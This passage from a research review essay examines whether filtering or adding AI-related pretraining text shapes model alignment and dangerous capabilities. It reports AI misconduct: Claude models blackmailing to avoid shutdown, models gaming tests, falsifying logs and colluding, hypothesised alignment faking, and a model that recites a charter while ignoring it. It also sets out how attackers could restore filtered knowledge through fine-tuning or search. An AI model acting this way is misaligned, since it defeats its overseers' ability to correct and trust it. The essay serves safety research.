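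The models cannot just have memorised particular answers, because the rate fell almost as far on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. The documents were also stories and articles rather than questions with lettered options. The fine-tuning on bad advice sharply raised the misaligned rates on this test, so the test responds to at least one kind of bad behaviour unrelated to its format.

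Other results suggest that the effect is narrow. Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction with likeable AI characters, including versions of public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories had far less effect than the targeted documents, even though the rewritten novels totaled about 880 million tokens. The researchers acknowledge that the targeted documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. Aligned documents lowered some of the base models' scores for dark personality traits, but post-training removed most of the differences on that test.

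The models may have learned an intermediate rule, that an AI turns down obvious chances to deceive people or gain power. Every test question presents such a chance and spells out both options, and the same model wrote both sets of questions. Such a rule would carry over to new questions of the same form, but we could infer little from it about how the models would behave on a programming task that doesn't present cheating as a moral choice.

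### OpenAI's attempt to extend the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test in more realistic situations. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning post-training, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering. They left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents.

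On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned documents best and the one trained on misaligned documents worst. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had.

This order did not hold consistently across seven other tests, which were conversational and included one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. On five of them, the model trained with aligned documents and the one trained with misaligned documents scored about the same. The model with aligned documents did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, but worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

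In the agentic tests, the models worked through tasks on their own and had chances to break rules secretly or to cheat on impossible programming problems. The three models' averages did not differ significantly. The model with aligned documents did best on two tests, which involved collusion between AI agents and falsifying logs, and worst on one that involved checking a long document.

In conversation, both kinds of documents gave scores at least as good as no documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misalignment of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. Tice and colleagues' model trained with misaligned documents also did better after post-training than their unfiltered model. They connect this with the finding that some 4chan text made a model easier to detoxify. However, their models that were given misaligned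 documents only late in training stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training, at 45% and 46%, so more exposure does not always help.

Alternatively, the documents may have taught the models to recognise tests. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of stories about AI systems under temptation may recognise a similar scenario as a test and behave well for that reason. The researchers had not checked for this. In both experiments, a control group trained on neutral documents about AI would also have helped separate the effect of what the documents recommend from the effect of their subject matter.

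OpenAI's negative result also has limits. The researchers used one type of document, added it after pretraining rather than throughout, and did not test filtering. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, if documents written to influence a model's choices had no consistent effect on its conduct in realistic tasks, removing scattered web pages about AI seems unlikely to have a large effect.

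### Whether post-training settles the matter

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems deceive their developers, and some readers told the group that publishing it could help bring that about. Tice and colleagues used the whole of *AI 2027* as source material for their test questions. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's values and that post-training matters much more. Claude does not behave like the Terminator, despite all the science fiction in its training data. Like its developer, it seems to care more about animal rights than most people who write on the internet. Its unintended habits, such as flattery, more often come from what post-training rewarded.

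AI Futures Project also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often games its tests. Claude then gamed tests more often, but every kind of post-training that addressed its behaviour greatly reduced the effect. The group expects post-training to use a growing share of computing and therefore to shape values more, but says it knows of no formal argument linking the two.

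Some of Tice and colleagues' own figures support this objection. They also tested OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose post-training recipe they had largely copied. It chose the misaligned action 15% of the time without training on their documents, compared with 13% for their model trained on aligned documents. A developer can therefore reach a similar score by other means, though the comparison cannot show which difference mattered, because OLMo-3's developers used both different pretraining data and an additional stage of reinforcement learning.

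The objection is weaker where post-training has gaps. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover tool use. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

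Kutasov and colleagues then trained a base model on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate dropped from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The effect is wider than the one OpenAI found, possibly because the documents explain why a character acts as it does and describe its whole outlook. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on scenarios close to a test can lower the measured rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. The same concern applies to Tice and colleagues' documents.

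Documents can also determine what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they are first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which this influence fails. They trained models with up to 110 billion parameters to choose ships for an invented trading company. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the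 time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and maximised profit 92% of the time if it had been trained on the profit documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making money, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

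The charter documents made little difference to a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, even though none of the training contradicted them. They raised the rate of following the charter by 8 points over a control, compared with 34 points after training on worked examples. When the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the profitable ship anyway. Baines and colleagues conclude that there is too little public evidence to say that such documents can solve the main difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

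Together, these experiments suggest that pretraining text about AI matters most in situations that later training doesn't cover or covers ambiguously, and that a small amount of contrary training can override its influence. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about how many important situations post-training will fail to cover as developers give AI systems more varied work.

Tice and colleagues offer another reason to care about a model's values before post-training, and it would apply even if post-training brought every model to the same score. A model might acquire an unwanted goal early in post-training, recognise that it is being trained, and then pretend to be aligned to keep further training from changing the goal. A model that starts close to the intended values would have less opportunity to pick up such a goal. They have not tested this. Their models are too small to show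 that kind of deception, and they used no reinforcement learning.

They argue more for adding good examples than for removing bad ones. But they do see a use for filtering out information that a misaligned model could exploit, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which might help it work out when someone is watching. Such a filter would be meant to keep out knowledge, like the filters in the biothreat papers, and a developer could evaluate it by testing the model's knowledge of how the monitoring works.

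## Whether facts and tendencies recover differently, and why

In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models were slow to regain knowledge about biothreats, even during long fine-tuning on relevant papers. But a model pretrained without harmful text complied with harmful requests once its prompt contained a few examples. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can durably keep out knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, such as scientific and engineering facts. They don't expect it to work for tendencies such as toxicity and attempted compliance with harmful requests, because a model can show these without precise knowledge.

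O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation. It is partly an attempt to reconcile their findings with *Safety Pretraining* and with Li and colleagues' experiments on 4chan posts, which both suggested that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be true of tendencies but not of facts.

The hypothesis combines precision and rarity, which don't always go together. Rarity makes a fact easier to filter out, and precision affects how hard it is to restore later. The usual dose of a common painkiller is precise but might appear on 5,000 web pages, so a filter that catches 98% of them would leave 100. If a laboratory procedure appears in only 40 documents, the same filter would probably leave one or none.

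### Counting what an attacker has to supply

Information theory gives a rough way to compare the two kinds of recovery. If a model assigns probability p to the right answer, then telling it the answer supplies log₂(1/p) bits of information. With four equally likely options, p is 1/4 and each answer supplies 2 bits. To restore 1,000 unrelated facts, an attacker therefore has to supply:

1,000 × log₂(4) = 2,000 bits

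Now suppose the attacker wants the model to be abusive, and the model has learned to write as eight personas, one of them abusive. If all eight are equally likely, picking out the abusive one takes log₂(8) = 3 bits. Even if filtering had reduced that persona's probability to one in a million, the attacker would need only about 20 bits. If each example in the prompt multiplies the persona's odds by 20, it supplies about 4.3 bits, so five examples would make the abusive persona more likely than not.

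The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, so that learning one doesn't help with the next, and that the model starts with no idea which option is right. It also assumes that the model has already learned to write as the abusive persona but rarely does so. Assuming only four options favors the attacker, because a fact with 1,000 possible values, such as a catalogue number, takes about 10 bits.

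But an attacker may not need all the facts. To score 70% on the 1,000 questions, the model needs to learn only 600 answers, because guessing will get about a quarter of the other 400 right. A particular misuse might depend on just 20 facts, which would take 200 bits at 10 bits each. That is still more than the persona requires, but the gap is much smaller.

Several experiments support the contrast between facts and tendencies. When Deeb and Roger taught a model some birth years it had never seen, its accuracy on other unseen birth years stayed close to guessing, as expected if each fact has to be supplied separately. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, 164 contrary examples made a model mostly ignore a charter it could still recite, so its tendency changed but its knowledge remained.

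The contrast also helps explain why suppressed facts return so quickly. If suppression training adds one adjustment on top of 1,000 intact facts, an attacker only has to undo that adjustment to get them all back. Filtering leaves no such adjustment to undo, provided the facts really are missing.

One result doesn't fit this account. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on biothreat papers, the suppression method called circuit breaking failed quickly, but it withstood their attempts to restore compliance with harmful requests. If restoring a tendency takes so little information, circuit breaking should have failed there too. The second attack was shorter, but that may not explain the difference, because circuit breaking had failed early in the first.

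Counting bits suggests which kind of recovery should be easier, but only experiments can show how much fine-tuning each kind takes. A text of 250 characters can hold 2,000 bits, and the papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack contain far more. So the filtered models must have remained behind for other reasons, perhaps because training is an inefficient way to store a fact that appears only once or twice.

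### How far the experiments are comparable

O'Brien and colleagues ran both sets of attacks behind their hypothesis, but the two differed in almost every respect:

| | Biothreat knowledge | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Training before the attack | Base model only | Instruction training as well |
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 steps | 1,218 steps |
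| Fine-tuning data | Scientific papers | Harmful requests with answers |
| Test | Factual questions | New harmful requests |

The last two rows may matter most. The models in the second column were trained on exactly what the test required, while those in the first were trained on papers and then tested with questions about them. How closely the training resembled the test may therefore explain some of the difference in recovery. The scores also measure different things, because a factual question has one right answer, but a model can comply with a request in many ways, and a grader may give partial credit for an attempt.

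Comparisons within a single model avoid most of these problems. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model learned the style of medical papers before the facts. Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered model still often continued toxic openings with toxic text, but it did not fully regain its ability to recognise subtle hate speech, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. These results fit the hypothesis, although neither experiment was designed to test it.

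Researchers could test this directly by filtering a set of facts and a tendency out of the same corpus. For example, they could invent a company with 1,000 arbitrary product codes and an unusually rude way of answering customers, and add documents about both to the pretraining data of only one of two otherwise identical models. They could then fine-tune the other model on a few of the company's letters at a time. If the hypothesis is right, that model should soon be rude to customers in general but reproduce only the codes that appeared in those letters. Since it would already have learned how to be rude from other text, the experiment would also show whether it matters that a tendency can be learned from many sources.

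### Facts that a model can work out

The figure of 2,000 bits falls if the model can infer some of the answers from permitted text. In general, the attacker has to supply:

Σ log₂(1/pᵢ) bits

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer to question i. If a model can narrow each of the 1,000 questions to two equally likely answers, the total is 1,000 bits. If it assigns 90% to every right answer, the total is 152 bits. The same documents are missing in both cases, but a model that reasons better needs less additional information to make up for them.

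The WMDP-Bio questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cover both arbitrary and inferable facts. Some are about what researchers observed in a particular experiment, which can't be worked out from general biology. Others are about a common difficulty in working with a certain kind of virus, which a good student might work out. A single score on this test therefore combines knowledge that should be hard to restore with facts a better model might infer on its own.

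Fine-tuning Maiwald and colleagues' protein models on non-viral measurements alone recovered part of the viral capability lost to filtering, which shows that inference can contribute to recovery in practice.

### Who supplies the facts

If a person has to find the missing information, as assumed so far, collecting it can be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite an estimate from the makers of WMDP that its datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce, compared with about 50 dollars of computing for one fine-tuning run. Because the estimate covers the tests as well as the collection of papers, they suggest that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert effort. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

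An AI agent with a search tool could do some of this work itself. Filtered models can already use a passage about biothreats in the prompt nearly as well as unfiltered models can, so the agent would not have to store the facts in its weights. It would still have to know what to look for, recognise useful results and judge whether they were reliable. A model that has never read about a subject may be poor at all of this, at least at first, but it can use each document it finds to work out what to search for next.

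The distinction between facts and tendencies still holds when a model can search, but search changes who does the work of restoring the facts. An agent might need only a few minutes to find information on public web pages. Search helps much less when the details are unpublished, or when people learn them mainly by practising in a laboratory.

### A skill in practice: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it is a skill that doesn't fit neatly into either half of the hypothesis. It requires some facts, such as how a particular operating system protects its memory. But much of the work is reading code closely, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess, as programmers do when they fix ordinary bugs.

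A model can also learn this skill through reinforcement learning, by attacking practice programs and getting feedback from a checker on which attempts worked. This feedback supplies information that would otherwise have to come from text, so a developer who filters only documents could miss an important source of the skill.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest goal than keeping the model from learning to hack.

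Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without these cuts, using its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the company's scores for the previous model, Kimi K3, and for a rival open model from DeepSeek:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
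| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 57.2 points over Kimi K3 without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The same drop doubled the share of unsolved tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, which may matter if those were the hardest ones. Still, the model whose later training left out cyber data was far better at exploiting software than its predecessor.

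This was probably not a test of pretraining filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. If Moonshot did not pretrain the model again, the cuts applied only to later training, and the weights still contained whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

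General training in programming may have produced the skill behind the high score, or it may have made the model better at using security knowledge from Kimi K3's pretraining. Some cyber data may also have escaped the cuts. Moonshot's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The first would be the worst for filtering, because a developer could prevent the model from gaining the skill only by giving up much of the programming ability that customers want.

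The scores are also Moonshot's own. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were public, but no independent test of the model's hacking skill seems to have appeared by early December. The nearest independent evidence is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in that assessment, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

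A table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology site, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 74.7% on ExploitBench. If the two tests were run in a similar way, the new open model is about as good at this task as the leading American models were in July. The same table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100%. On ExploitGym, another exploit test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 20.7% and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%. Moonshot may well have met its goal of staying behind the frontier, but the leading models had improved a lot since July.

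An attacker who wanted to restore the missing skill would need a large cluster of GPUs just to hold the model. IT之家 reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, and that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision. With that many active parameters, fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, as in the biothreat attack, would take roughly 190 exaFLOPs, or about $640 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed. But reinforcement learning, which seems a likelier way to restore a skill, could take far more computing.

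### Worst-case tests before release

Other developers have fine-tuned their own open-weight models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025. It said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the model's pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it did not explain how. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much biology the filtering removed.

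In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in a programming environment.

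The resulting models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This attack was realistic because it combined fine-tuning with search, but it provides little evidence about whether the filter worked. The researchers had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to train in the same way. The model might have fallen short of o3 in biology because it lacked facts, because those facts were hard to find online, or because it was generally less capable. It also fell short in cybersecurity, where the biology filter should have made little difference, so lower general ability plausibly explains at least part of the result.

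The American company Thinking Machines Lab made a similar decision in 2026 about its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company tested whether the models knew about dangerous subjects and could use that knowledge. It also had four outside organisations test Inkling, and ran a fine-tuning study to bring out the worst it could do. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. As with gpt-oss, this conclusion compares the model with what attackers can already download and does not show that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

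Thinking Machines Lab also wants to know whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It is particularly interested in whether choosing pretraining data carefully or intervening after pretraining could reduce capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, which it calls an active research question. This focus on specialised knowledge resembles O'Brien and colleagues' distinction, but the company's main example of danger is hacking. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking may depend less on specialised knowledge than biology does.

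### Whether capable models will rebuild what is missing

The rival view is that filtering works only on less capable models. A model that understands chemistry and biology well, and can reason at length, might work out dangerous knowledge that was missing from its training data. Removing the name of a weapon from that data would not help much if somebody could describe the weapon's function in neutral terms and ask for a design. A developer could not remove the abilities the model would use to rebuild the missing knowledge without also making it worse at ordinary science.

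Some evidence from computer security suggests that models can now develop techniques for themselves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted attack route. Given only a goal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. Both models reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run cost 168 dollars with GPT-6.2 Astra and 429 dollars with GPT-6 Astra.

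The models had several advantages in the test. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended. More importantly for filtering, none of the models had been kept from learning about security. The test shows that they can go beyond what they have read, but they may have needed a great deal of security knowledge to do so. A filtered model of similar ability might have failed or taken longer to succeed.

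Defenders of filtering can reply that knowledge of laboratory biology is harder to rebuild than knowledge of computer security, because many of its important details are arbitrary. If no general principle determines which of many similar conditions works with a particular organism, a model cannot deduce the answer. Someone has to test the conditions or find a record of an earlier test.

Finding the right condition by experiment can take far longer in a laboratory than on a computer. An experiment with a yes-or-no result supplies at most 1 bit, so finding the right one of 1,000 equally likely conditions takes at least ten experiments, even if each rules out half of the remaining candidates. A program can run ten tests in seconds. In a laboratory where each experiment takes a week, ten would take more than two months, and contamination or poor technique could make any result misleading. Poor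 technique would also hinder an attacker who had every fact, so this part of the difficulty doesn't depend on filtering.

The reply is weaker for knowledge that follows from general principles, and it would become weaker if models could run accurate simulations or direct automated laboratories. It also depends on the details being unavailable through search. Filtering therefore seems most promising for arbitrary experimental details that are hard to find and slow to test, and least promising for skills that a model can practise on a computer with immediate feedback.

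Experiments on model size do not yet show how quickly better reasoning will make up for missing documents. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text set larger models back more, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 1,500 times as many. Much larger models might begin to infer what they had not read. Researchers could check by testing filtered models of increasing size on both arbitrary and inferable facts, letting them reason at length before answering.
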